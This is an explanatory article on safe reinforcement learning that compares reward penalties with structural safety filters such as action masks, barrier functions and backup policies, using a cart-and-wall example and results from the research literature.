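# Reward penalties and structural constraints as ways to make learned controllers safe

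## Two places to put safety in a learned controller

A learned controller follows a rule produced by training, whereas most automatic controllers follow rules written by an engineer. Researchers have trained such controllers to control walking in humanoid robots, switch lines in simulated power grids and set drug doses. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the controller acts, receives a numerical score and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. On its own, this method doesn't rule out any action, so training makes a dangerous action more likely if it scores well.

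Engineers can try to keep a learned controller safe by changing its reward or by constraining the system around it. A reward penalty lowers the controller's score whenever a bad outcome occurs, so that training steers it away from that outcome. Engineers can also build structural constraints into the system so that dangerous actions never reach the motors, whatever the controller has learned. Researchers disagree about which method holds up better, especially in conditions the controller was not trained on.

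### How training produces a controller

At each time step, the controller observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) lists location, speed and direction as typical parts of a state, and acceleration and braking as typical actions. The reward is a single number that the designer assigns to the outcome. The policy is the rule that maps the observed state to an action. Today it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers.

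An action that pays off now can cause trouble later, so the target of training is the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps ahead counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. With γ at 0.9, it counts for almost nothing, and even a reward twenty steps ahead counts for only 12 per cent. The choice of γ therefore affects how far ahead a disaster can be and still influence what the controller learns.

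A policy learns by trial and error. It starts close to random. An algorithm runs it many times, usually in simulation, and makes actions followed by high returns more likely. The algorithm has no list of correct actions to copy, so a crash affects training only by changing the return. After training, the policy normally no longer uses the reward. It picks actions from the state alone, and any tendency to avoid danger is encoded in the network's weights.

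### A cart and a wall

Take a cart on a straight track with a wall at position 1. Its motor can change its speed at any rate between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration). The state is the cart's position p and its speed v towards the wall. Failure means hitting the wall.

It takes a little arithmetic to tell whether a moving cart is safe. Under full braking the cart loses one unit of speed per unit of time, so from speed v it needs a time v to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, and it covers a distance of v²/2. The cart can stay off the wall only if that distance fits into the track it has left:

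v²/2 ≤ 1 − p

At position 0.5, half a unit of track remains and the highest safe speed is exactly 1. A cart that passes this point at speed 1.2 needs 0.72 units to stop, so it can no longer avoid crashing, although it has not crashed yet. Even with the brakes fully on, it reaches the wall at a speed of about 0.66.

Control engineers often use this example. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) works through a car approaching a wall with the same acceleration limits, and calls the states from which the car can't avoid hitting the wall "inevitable" collision states. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the stopping distance at speed v for any braking power b as v²/2b, so a cart with half the braking power needs twice the distance to stop at the same speed.

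The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter, which in the example are those in which the cart has reached the wall. The safe set, which mathematicians call the viability kernel, contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. A state outside the safe set is infeasible, so position 0.5 at speed 1.2 is infeasible even though the cart has not yet reached the wall. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a system that leaves the kernel fails within finite time. When the system's motion is partly random, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the kernel as the states from which failure is avoidable with probability one.

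One line of algebra describes the cart's whole safe set, but the safe sets of real machines are rarely that simple. The general method for computing a safe set divides the range of possible states into a grid, and the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables, far fewer than a humanoid robot has.

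### The same cart made safe in two ways

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests safety methods on almost exactly this system, with a reward that draws the cart toward the wall. The allowed positions are between −1 and 1, but the reward is highest at 2 and −2, so the best-scoring behaviour takes the cart past the limit. Without protection, training on such a reward produces a cart that crashes.

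The designer can put safety in the reward by subtracting a penalty when the cart hits the wall. This is a form of reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward to steer learning. In the simplest version, which Massiani and colleagues study, the penalty for failure is a fixed amount. Zhang and colleagues describe a penalty that grows with the distance past the limit.

The size and timing of the penalty both matter. Suppose the cart is twenty steps from the wall, γ is 0.9 and the penalty is 10. Discounting shrinks the penalty to about 1.2. If driving at full speed earns 2 more units of discounted reward than stopping, crashing still has the higher return, and training favours it. A penalty of 100 reverses the result, because the discounted loss of about 12 outweighs the gain of 2. The penalty also arrives only at the wall, after the last moment when braking would have been enough,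 so training has to carry the loss back across all the steps in between before the policy learns to brake in time.

The structural approach leaves the reward unchanged and puts a safety filter between the policy and the motor. The filter checks each action that the policy outputs and replaces the unsafe ones. It is an example of a structural constraint, a limit that holds because of how engineers built the system. Suppose that the cart is at position 0.5 with a speed of 0.95, that it acts every 0.1 units of time, and that the policy outputs full acceleration. One step later the cart would be at 0.6 and moving at 1.05. It would need 0.55 units of distance to stop, but only 0.4 would remain. The filter therefore replaces the acceleration with full braking, which brings the cart to position 0.59 at a speed of 0.85. It then has 0.41 units left and needs only 0.36 to stop. Milder braking, at a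 rate of about 0.48, would also be just enough, and filters differ in which replacement they use.

The filter here tests the stopping distance. A cruder filter that looked only one step ahead for contact with the wall would accept a cart at position 0.5 and speed 1.2, because the cart would not reach the wall in that step. By the time the cruder filter predicted contact, no action could prevent it.

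A filter of this kind can sit behind any controller, including a human one. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system that had been on the jets for less than two years then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed a model of the aircraft and the terrain, but not of the pilot's behavior.

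A third option is to count crashes as a separate cost during training and look for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected total cost stays under a set limit. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) point out in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that a limit on an expected total is weaker than safety at every step, so a cart that crashes in one run out of a thousand may still satisfy it.

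### The claim in dispute

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) concludes that safety and generalisation in this field are "best achieved through architectural design rather than increasingly complex reward engineering". Malik trained controllers for simulated transmission grids, where the main danger is a line carrying more current than it can bear. A filter simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would overload.

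The argument for this conclusion is that a penalty gives "only a soft guarantee". It makes an unsafe action less likely but still possible, so the policy may take that action while exploring during training, or later, in a situation that training never covered. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) make a similar criticism of methods that build safety into the training objective in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They write that such methods can perform well in tests but have no formal guarantee and could still fail catastrophically in use.

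Malik's worry about uncovered situations concerns distribution shift, the standard name for a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. In the grid work, this happens when a power line drops out, or when a controller trained only on a small grid is used on a large one. For the cart, an example would be grease on the rails. If grease halves the braking power, the highest safe speed at position 0.5 falls from 1 to about 0.71.

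There are reasons to be careful with this claim. "Architectural design" in Malik's system covers both the filter and the division of the controller into a high-level policy and a low-level executor, so a good result could come from either. The reward also included safety terms, which penalised overloads and grid collapse. The experiments compare different architectures but include no variant with a heavier penalty, so they cannot by themselves show that better reward design would have fallen short. The claim is most interesting as a general principle, but in that form it also combines several questions that could have different answers.

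One question is whether a penalty can express the constraint at all. The cart with a penalty of 10 crashed and the cart with a penalty of 100 did not, which suggests that the problem may just be that designers set penalties too low. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty is always enough to make the best policy safe. Their result covers exact optimal policies and does not account for the approximation errors of real training, so we need evidence to tell how far it applies in practice.

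Both approaches are prone to conservatism, which means that the controller loses performance by avoiding safe actions. Zhang and colleagues note that a small penalty weight can permit violations, while a large one can make the policy too cautious. For structural constraints, Yun and colleagues observe that methods with strict guarantees are often over-conservative because engineers can verify only part of the true safe set. A filter designed for half the cart's real braking power would limit its speed to 0.71 at position 0.5, although a speed of 1 would be safe.

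Malik's claim depends most on what happens under distribution shift, and both approaches can fail on the greasy track. A policy that learned to brake on dry rails brakes too late, and a filter that still uses the dry-rail formula allows a speed of 0.95 at position 0.5, which also ends in a crash. Malik describes the filter's protection as independent of the training distribution. That is true of a filter with a hand-written model, but the protection still depends on the model being right. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system departs significantly from it. Some filters are also trained, and Derajić warns that low error on sampled states guarantees nothing outside the training distribution. The structural constraint has a clear advantage in the cart's case because an engineer who learns about the grease can correct a single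 number in the filter, whereas the policy may need retraining.

Finally, even a perfect filter needs a reward to determine where the cart should go and how fast, because a cart that never leaves position 0 always satisfies the filter but is useless. The filter is also insufficient once the cart is in an infeasible state, because no available action passes the test and a plain filter cannot select one. At position 0.5 and speed 1.2, for example, the cart crashes at speed 0.66 if it brakes fully and at speed 1.2 if it coasts. Choosing between these actions requires a measure of how bad each crash would be, which the safe set does not provide.

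## The case for building safety into the structure

Training optimizes expected return, an average over many runs, so a policy can make up for one disaster by doing slightly better in thousands of other runs. A designer who wants the disaster never to happen needs a guarantee that holds in every run, including runs unlike any in the training data. Supporters of structural constraints argue that optimizing an average can't provide this guarantee, but a component outside the learned policy can. Malik describes safety in such a system as a "runtime invariant", a condition that holds at every step of operation regardless of how good the policy is.

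A structural constraint also protects the controller from the first step of training, when the policy is still close to random. A penalty has an effect only after the controller has crashed often enough to learn from it, which is acceptable in a simulator but expensive on a real robot. Supporters also say that penalties stop working in practice when accidents are very rare, and they can point to a proof that a controller trained behind a good enough filter can earn as much reward in the long run as the best safe controller.

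### Rare accidents

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car that learns to overtake. Each attempt has a return of −r if it ends in an accident and between −1 and 1 otherwise. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average return by p × r. When that product is small, a reckless policy that completes more overtakes still has a higher average return. To push the accident rate down to p, the designer therefore has to set r well above 1/p. For their example of an acceptable rate, one in a billion, the penalty would have to be many billions.

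A penalty of this size makes the learning signal extremely noisy. Training estimates from a sample of attempts which changes to the policy would raise the average return. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the variance, a measure of how widely the individual returns scatter. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

Var(R) ≥ (p − p²)r² − 2p(1 − p)r − (1 − p)²

which is roughly pr² when r is larger than 1/p. With p at one in a billion and r at ten billion, accidents lower the average return by 10, enough to outweigh any gain from reckless driving. The variance is then about 100 billion and its square root, the standard deviation, about 316,000, although every return without an accident lies between −1 and 1. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so it takes about 100 billion attempts to estimate the average return to within 1.

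An accident occurs on average once in a billion attempts, so the data usually contain no sign of the penalty. In the three researchers' demonstration, a merging task, an attempt lasts about 25 seconds, so a billion attempts would take about 790 years of driving. When an accident does occur, that single attempt has the weight of ten billion ordinary ones. The usual remedy for noisy returns is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the typical return, but that doesn't help here because the estimate is just as noisy.

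They conclude that the remedy has to be a "new architectural design", and they split the driving policy in two. A trained network chooses what they call desires, which are a target speed, a position across the lanes and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way, go first or keep a distance. A planner with no learned parts turns the desires into a cost function and searches for the path that minimizes it while satisfying hard constraints, such as staying on the road and keeping clear of the predicted paths of other vehicles. However badly training goes, the network can only influence which of the permitted paths the car takes.

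The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the penalty arrives only at the accident itself and that accidents occur in training at their natural rate. A designer can change either condition, by penalising near misses, which are far more common, or by starting simulated attempts in dangerous positions. Both steps help, but they require someone to work out in advance what leads to an accident, which is also a large part of the work of building a filter. The argument is also weak at ordinary accident rates. With p at one in a hundred and r at 1,000, accidents again lower the average by 10, but the variance is only about 10,000, and so is the number of attempts needed for the same accuracy. The difficulty with penalties arises when accidents are already rare and must be made extremely rare.

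### Masks and one-step checks

The simplest structural constraint is an action mask, which suits controllers that choose from a short list of actions. The network gives each action a score, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero before the controller draws an action. For example, the cart's policy might give braking, coasting and accelerating, its only three actions, probabilities of 10, 20 and 70 per cent. If the mask forbids acceleration, the cart coasts with probability two-thirds and brakes with probability one-third, and it cannot accelerate in training or in use.

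A mask needs a rule that identifies the forbidden actions in each state. In simple cases the rule can be a table. In others, engineers use a simulator to look one step ahead, as in Malik's grid filter. When the filter rejects an action that would overload a line, it searches a small, precomputed set of corrections, such as disconnecting a line or shifting generation between power stations. Among the corrections that pass the same test, it picks the one that differs from the rejected action in the fewest controls.

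The cart shows how a one-step check works when the actions are continuous. Let the time unit be a second, so that the cart acts every 0.1 seconds. It is at position 0.5 with a speed of 0.9, and the policy proposes an acceleration of 1. For any acceleration a, the state after one step is

new position = 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.005a = 0.59 + 0.005a

new speed = 0.9 + 0.1a

The new state is safe if the stopping distance fits into the remaining track:

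(0.9 + 0.1a)²/2 ≤ 1 − (0.59 + 0.005a)

Expanding the square gives

0.405 + 0.09a + 0.005a² ≤ 0.41 − 0.005a

and collecting the terms and multiplying by 200 gives

a² + 19a − 1 ≤ 0

The largest a that satisfies this is (−19 + √365)/2, so the filter cuts the acceleration from 1 to about 0.05. The proposed acceleration of 1 would take the cart to position 0.595 at a speed of 1, where it would need 0.5 units to stop but have only 0.405.

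The filter needs to look only one step ahead because it checks whether the next state is in the safe set. From any state in that set, at least one action leads to another state in the set, so the filter will have an acceptable action at every later step. A check that only looks for failure in the next step doesn't guarantee this. Malik's filter tests for overloads, so it offers a weaker guarantee than the word "invariant" suggests. It could accept an action that leaves the grid within its limits now but bound to exceed them soon.

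The driving planner has a similar gap. In the experiments of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a path consists of ten points 0.1 seconds apart, so the constraints cover only the next second. They assume a speed of about 16 metres per second, and a car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs two seconds to stop from that speed. A path can therefore satisfy every constraint and still end where a crash is unavoidable.

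### Barrier functions and the nearest allowed action

A drawback of the cart's filter is that it can brake abruptly. After one step at an acceleration of 0.05, the cart is exactly on the edge of the safe set, where only full braking keeps it safe. A filter that always gives the policy as much freedom as possible would go from slight acceleration to full braking within a tenth of a second.

A control barrier function makes the approach more gradual. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. For the cart, a good choice is the stopping distance to spare:

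h = (1 − p) − v²/2

At position 0.5 and speed 0.9, h is 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large, so it may fall quickly. As the cart nears the edge, the permitted rate of decrease shrinks towards zero, and at the edge h may not fall at all, so the cart can't cross.

For controllers that act in steps, Kushwaha and Biron give a version that needs no derivatives. With positive values of h counted as safe, it reads

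h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now)

where η, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that the system may use up in one step. In the cart's case the next margin is 0.005 − 0.095a − 0.005a². With η at 1 the cart may spend the whole margin, and the limit is the same 0.05 as before. With η at 0.5 it has to keep half, so it must brake at a rate of at least 0.46. With η at 0.1 it must brake at 0.89. Lower values make the braking start earlier and build up more smoothly, at the price of conservatism, since the cart could safely have braked later. The cart can always meet the condition, because full braking leaves h unchanged.

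Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The cart's distance from the wall, 1 − p, doesn't work because its rate of change is −v, so the condition places no limit on the acceleration, which is all the controller chooses. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out more generally in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that a geometric limit alone does not guarantee that some action can prevent a later violation. A valid barrier function has to account for speed and for the limits of the motors and brakes, and no one-line formula does this for a complicated machine.

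Most machines have several controls, such as steering and throttle, so many different actions may satisfy the condition. The usual filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal by solving a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The vector u contains the controls. The term f(x) describes how the state x moves when the controls are at zero, and g(x) describes how the controls change that movement. Multiplying the combined movement by ∇h, the slope of h, gives the rate at which h changes, and α may now be any increasing function that is zero at zero. Because u enters the condition linearly, the allowed actions lie on one side of a flat boundary. The filter leaves a proposal on the allowed side unchanged and moves any other proposal to the nearest allowed point. Finding that point is a quadratic program, and computers solve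 small ones very fast. Yun and colleagues needed 0.82 milliseconds per decision for a simulated quadrotor with 312 such inequalities. For the cart, which has a single control, the solution is the smaller of the proposal and the limit.

The nearest allowed action may be a poor one for the task. If a robot heads straight for a pillar, the closest safe action may be to continue in the same direction more and more slowly, until the robot stops in front of the pillar and stays there. This problem is called deadlock. Kushwaha and Biron list it as an open problem for barrier filters, along with states in which no action satisfies the condition. Training the policy with the filter in place can help with deadlock, because standing still earns little reward and the policy can learn to steer round the pillar.

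### Backup policies

With a backup policy, the engineer does not have to search for a formula. The engineer supplies a fallback controller and a small region in which that controller provably keeps the system forever. For the cart, the fallback is full braking, and the region is the set of states where the cart is stopped short of the wall. Kim and colleagues call a state recoverable if the fallback can bring the system from that state to the region within a set time, without any violation on the way. The recoverable states make up part of the true safe set, often a large part. The engineer does not have to compute them in advance, because the filter can test any state by simulating the fallback from it.

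Model predictive shielding applies this test directly. At each step, the filter simulates the policy's proposal for one step, followed by the fallback. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the region, the system carries out the proposal. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback's action. With an acceleration of 1, the simulated cart reaches position 0.595 at speed 1 and the brakes stop it at 1.095, beyond the wall, so the filter rejects the proposal. With an acceleration of 0, the cart reaches 0.59 at speed 0.9 and stops at 0.995, just before the wall, so the filter accepts the proposal. These results match the algebra above, but the filter doesn't need a formula for the safe set. Every accepted action also leads to a state from which the simulation has shown that the fallback works, so the system can use the fallback if the next proposal fails the test.

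When model predictive shielding rejects a proposal, it switches completely to the fallback, so the cart brakes at full power even though an acceleration of 0.05 would have been safe. A backup control barrier function is less abrupt. It applies the barrier condition at many points along the fallback's simulated path, then solves the quadratic program to find the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition at every point.

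Kim and colleagues trace the conservatism of model predictive shielding and the backup barrier function to a shared source. Both methods' decisions depend on whether the system could abandon the policy's action almost immediately, but sometimes it is safer to continue. In one simulation, a robot has to travel along a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway moves through it at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback is to hide in a pocket in the side wall. With either method, the robot returned to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached its goal. A third method, gatekeeper, simulates switching to the fallback at many different times and looks for the latest one that works. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once, let the obstacle pass and then drove to the goal. Averaged over five trials, gatekeeper left the policy's action unchanged in 87.5 per cent of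 steps, compared with 55.3 per cent for model predictive shielding and 28.8 per cent for the backup barrier function. Each gatekeeper decision took about 1.3 milliseconds when the simulations ran in parallel.

All three methods depend on a good fallback, because a weak one can recover from only a few states. Yun and colleagues therefore train the fallback. A simple linear controller, which they can verify mathematically, holds the system in a small region around a steady state. Outside that region, a neural network steers the system towards it. In training, the network earns a reward of βᴺ, with β slightly below 1, if it reaches the region safely after N steps, and zero if it fails, so faster safe arrivals earn more. In a lane-keeping task, the trained fallback with a long time limit could recover from 98 per cent of the true safe set on the cross-section they checked.

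Nobody has to prove anything about this network, because the filter simulates it afresh in each state. If the network steers badly, the simulation fails and the filter becomes more restrictive. Part of the structure thus comes from reward-based training, but a training error reduces performance without affecting safety, provided that the simulation is accurate. The computation required grows with about the cube of the number of state variables, far more slowly than for a grid over all possible states.

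### Training with the filter in place

A filter can be added to a finished policy, but that policy was trained without it and may keep proposing actions that the filter blocks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training with the filter in place. The first treats the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter may change it slightly, and the algorithm learns from the result. The second makes the filter the last layer of the policy network, called a differentiable projection layer. Training can then work backwards from the executed action, through the filter, to the network's weights, because calculus gives the change in the quadratic program's solution for a given change in the proposed action.

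Yun and colleagues use such a layer and prove that its output satisfies the safety conditions for any weights, so even an untrained network is safe. They also prove that, with the layer, the network can still approximate any safe policy it could approximate without it.

Both ways of training suffer from a problem that Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. For the cart at position 0.5 and speed 0.9, the filter turns every proposal between 0.05 and 1 into the same action, so they all have the same return. If the best action is gentle braking at −0.3 and the policy proposes 0.8, changing the proposal slightly in either direction does not change the return, and training has no indication of which way to move it. With several controls, the return is flat only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, so training can still move the proposal along the boundary.

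Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the safety filter is part of the environment or a projection layer. For some algorithms with randomised policies, the training updates are also identical. With deterministic policies the two setups differ, and in their experiments aliasing did more harm to the projection layer. The layer's derivative is exactly zero in the blocked direction. When the filter is part of the environment, the algorithm relies on a second network that estimates returns, and errors in those estimates may leave a small gradient to follow.

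The common remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. If the cart's policy proposes 1 and the filter allows 0.05, the penalty is 0.90 times a chosen weight. For a proposal of 0.8 it is 0.56 times the weight, so the penalty again pushes the policy towards the safe range during training. With suitable corrections, the projection layer matched or outperformed the other setup in a range of tasks. Structural methods thus often include a reward penalty. This penalty is much easier to learn from than a penalty for crashes because it applies whenever the filter changes an action. Too small a weight can slow learning but cannot cause an accident.

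### A filter that costs nothing

Engineers often assume that a filter limits what a controller can achieve. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that with a perfect filter this is not so. Call an action safe in a given state if every state that could follow it lies in the safe set. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

- Whatever the policy proposes, the filter outputs a safe action.
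- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

They then define a filtered problem in which the filter is part of the environment. When the policy proposes action a in state s, the environment executes the filtered action φ(s, a) and returns the reward for it. The policy can propose any action, and the system will stay in the safe set.

The proof compares the best achievable return in the two problems. In the original problem, with the controller restricted to safe actions, the best return V(s) from state s satisfies

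V(s) = max over safe a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over chance. In the filtered problem it satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E V(s′) ]

where s′ is now the state that follows φ(s, a). As a runs through all possible actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. It is never unsafe, because the filter outputs only safe actions, and it takes every safe value, because the filter leaves safe proposals alone. For the cart at position 0.5 and speed 0.9, proposals from −1 to 1 become actions from −1 to 0.05, which is the whole safe range. Both maxima therefore cover the same actions, and the two equations are the same. Since γ is below 1, they have only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal.

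A policy whose return is within a small ε of the best in the filtered problem is therefore also within ε of the best safe policy in the real one, as long as the same filter stays in place during use. The designer has no penalty weight to tune, and one filter works for any number of tasks on the same machine. Oh and colleagues report simulations with a small robot car that agree with the theorem.

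The theorem assumes that training starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that the dynamics and the reward stay the same, and that a perfect filter exists. Bounded rewards are easy to arrange. Starting in the safe set is easy in a laboratory, where an engineer places the robot, but harder on a road, where a driver may hand over control when the car is already sliding. Assuming constant dynamics is reasonable over an afternoon but doubtful over a year, because tyres wear, batteries age and loads change.

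The perfect filter is the hardest assumption to meet because it requires the exact safe set, which engineers can compute only for systems with a few state variables. The robot car that Oh and colleagues simulated has at least 40 sensor readings, so they trained neural networks to approximate the filter. The definition of a safe state also requires certainty. If random disturbances can be of any size, as in the bell-curve noise of many simulations, no state counts as safe, because some gust could always push the cart into the wall. The theorem therefore suits systems whose disturbances have a known upper limit.

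Real filters either let some unsafe actions through, which loses the safety guarantee, or block some safe actions, which can keep the guarantee but give up some return. Yun and colleagues prove that the best policy behind a backup-based filter is the best one the fallback can certify. If the fallback can certify the best safe policy overall, the two are the same.

The result also concerns the best policy that exists, which training may not find. Oh and colleagues show that an algorithm with a proof of convergence is still guaranteed to converge in the filtered problem, under the usual conditions on exploration. But Markgraf and colleagues point out that algorithms rarely find optimal policies when states and actions are continuous, and that action aliasing gives them another way to get stuck. The theorem refutes the claim that filters must reduce performance, but experiments are needed to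 measure how much a particular filter reduces it.

### The model and the definition of unsafe

The main objection to structural constraints is that a filter is only as good as its model of the system and its definition of unsafe. Yun and colleagues state that their guarantees require a known deterministic model or a differentiable simulator, and that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

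Engineers can allow for some error in the model if they know how large it might be. Suppose the cart's true braking power lies between 0.9 and 1. A filter that assumes 0.9 is safe throughout that range, and it lowers the highest permitted speed at position 0.5 only from 1 to about 0.95. The effect is larger near the edge of the safe set. At a speed of 0.9, this filter makes the cart brake at a rate of 0.39, where the exact one would allow a slight acceleration. An error outside the assumed range, like the one caused by grease on the rails, breaks the guarantee.

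The filter's model also doesn't include the reward or the policy, so an engineer can measure the brakes, test the filter on its own and keep relying on the results after someone retrains the policy. A policy trained with a penalty has no separate part to test in this way. This advantage shrinks when the filter is a neural network. One of the two trained filters that Oh and colleagues tested let some violations through because of approximation errors.

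Defining "unsafe" is harder, because a filter permits everything the definition leaves out. Malik names voltage limits among the constraints whose violation can start a blackout, but the filter checks line loads and the splitting of the grid, not voltage. It would allow an action that relieved a line but pushed voltage past its limits. A penalty has the same weakness, since a designer who leaves voltage out of the filter could just as easily leave it out of the reward.

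Once the definition is settled, a designer who applies a penalty only has to recognise a failure after it has happened, while a designer who builds a filter has to predict it from the current state and the proposed action, early enough to prevent it. For a line load or a stopping distance, the prediction takes a short calculation. Anyone can see that a humanoid robot has fallen, but predicting the fall in time requires an accurate model of dozens of joints and of the contact between the feet and the floor.

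## The case for putting safety into the reward

A designer who uses a penalty has to recognise a failure but doesn't have to predict it. During training, the policy learns which earlier actions led to the failure, and once trained it runs without a model of the system or a filter to check its actions. The strongest argument for penalties is that, with the right penalty, the policy with the highest return is also safe, so a single training process can teach it both to do the task and to avoid danger.

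Supporters of reward penalties argue that a large enough penalty makes every policy that risks a disaster worse on average than some policy that doesn't, so the policy with the best average never fails. They are responding to an objection from supporters of structural constraints, who point out that training optimises average reward, which can be high even for a policy that occasionally causes a disaster. The response depends on whether such a penalty exists, how large it has to be and whether a designer can find it.

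### Why a finite penalty can be enough

Massiani and colleagues prove that such a penalty exists for deterministic systems, in which an action taken in a given state always has the same result. They assume that rewards are bounded, that the system starts inside the safe set, and that once it leaves the safe set, it fails within some fixed number of steps T, whatever the controller does. Under these conditions, there is a threshold above which any fixed penalty makes every optimal controller safe. Each of these controllers also earns the highest return on the original reward that any safe controller can earn.

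The proof compares two controllers that act identically until one of them leaves the safe set. Up to that moment they have earned the same. The controller that stays inside can still earn at least some fixed amount, because rewards have a lower limit and it never pays the penalty. The controller that leaves will fail within T steps, so its remaining return is at most

R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − γᵀP

where R is the highest reward available outside the safe set and P is the penalty. Only the second term depends on P, so the designer can push the total as low as necessary by raising P. Once it is low enough, leaving the safe set is always the worse choice.

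An optimal controller therefore never incurs the penalty, so in theory a larger penalty does no harm. For the cart twenty steps from the wall, stopping reduced the reward by 2 units and discounting left about 12 per cent of the penalty, so stopping is the better choice when the penalty exceeds 2/0.1216, or about 16.5. Penalties of 17, 100 and a million all meet this condition, and the return from stopping is the same in each case.

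The theorem also implies that, with a large enough penalty, the best achievable return from any state inside the safe set is higher than from any state outside it. An engineer who knows these returns can choose a threshold in the gap and test whether a state is safe by checking whether its return is above the threshold. If the returns also vary smoothly inside the safe set, subtracting the threshold from them gives a control barrier function. Training with a penalty can therefore, in principle, produce this function, which filter designers find hard to write down.

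The time limit T is the assumption most open to question. It holds for the cart, because a cart that can no longer stop hits the wall before full braking would have brought it to rest. It fails for many smooth models. A pendulum that has tipped just past the steepest angle its motor can hold begins to fall very slowly, and there is no upper limit on how long the fall can take. Massiani and colleagues answer that such models are inaccurate in this respect. A common model of walking, for example, contains states from which a fall is certain but takes infinitely many steps, which doesn't happen to real walkers.

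### How large the penalty has to be

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive an explicit threshold under similar assumptions. In their version, a failed system stays in the failed state forever and receives −C at every step. Let H be the largest number of steps that can pass between entering an infeasible state and failing, and let all other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. An unsafe action earns at most r_max for H steps and then −C at every later step, which adds up to

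[r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ]/(1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the controller can avoid failure forever, so it is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if

r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min

and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ at 0.99, C has to exceed about 1.7 when H is 100, and about 151 when H is 500. The penalty C applies at every step after the failure, so it is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ), or 100C at this γ.

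| Steps to failure (H) | C at γ = 0.99 | Single penalty at γ = 0.99 | Single penalty at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 | 105 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 | 649 |
| 1,000 | 23,200 | 2.3 million | 1,720 |

The threshold grows so quickly because the penalty arrives up to H steps after the mistake, and discounting multiplies its weight in the decision by γᴴ. At γ = 0.99, every 69 extra steps halve that weight, so the designer has to double the penalty to compensate. The reward for making the mistake hardly changes, because the discounted rewards a controller can collect before it fails total at most 100 units. For long delays, almost all of the increase in the penalty therefore serves to offset the discount.

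H counts only the steps after the point of no return. Discounting also shrinks the penalty for a distant crash when the cart is far from the wall, but the cart can still brake later, so it has not yet made a mistake. Thomas and colleagues point out that for a car approaching a pedestrian, H is at most the number of steps the car needs to stop, which depends on how often the controller acts. If the car needs five seconds to stop, this limit is 100 steps at twenty decisions per second and 500 at a hundred. Speeding up the controller without adjusting γ can therefore make an adequate penalty far too small.

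The last column shows that raising γ greatly reduces the single penalty, which falls towards H as γ approaches 1. H is the most reward a doomed controller could collect before failing. But a longer horizon doesn't always lower the exact threshold. Massiani and colleagues describe a robot on a shelf that loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 unit per unit of time while it falls. Suppose the drive to the far end takes 5 units of time and the fall takes 1. If discounting shrinks rewards to 37 per cent over 0.2 units of time, their formula gives a threshold of about 59. If the same shrinkage takes 1 unit of time, the threshold is 4.4. With hardly any discounting, it rises again, towards 6, because a robot at the edge gives almost full weight to the losses it will suffer along the shelf.

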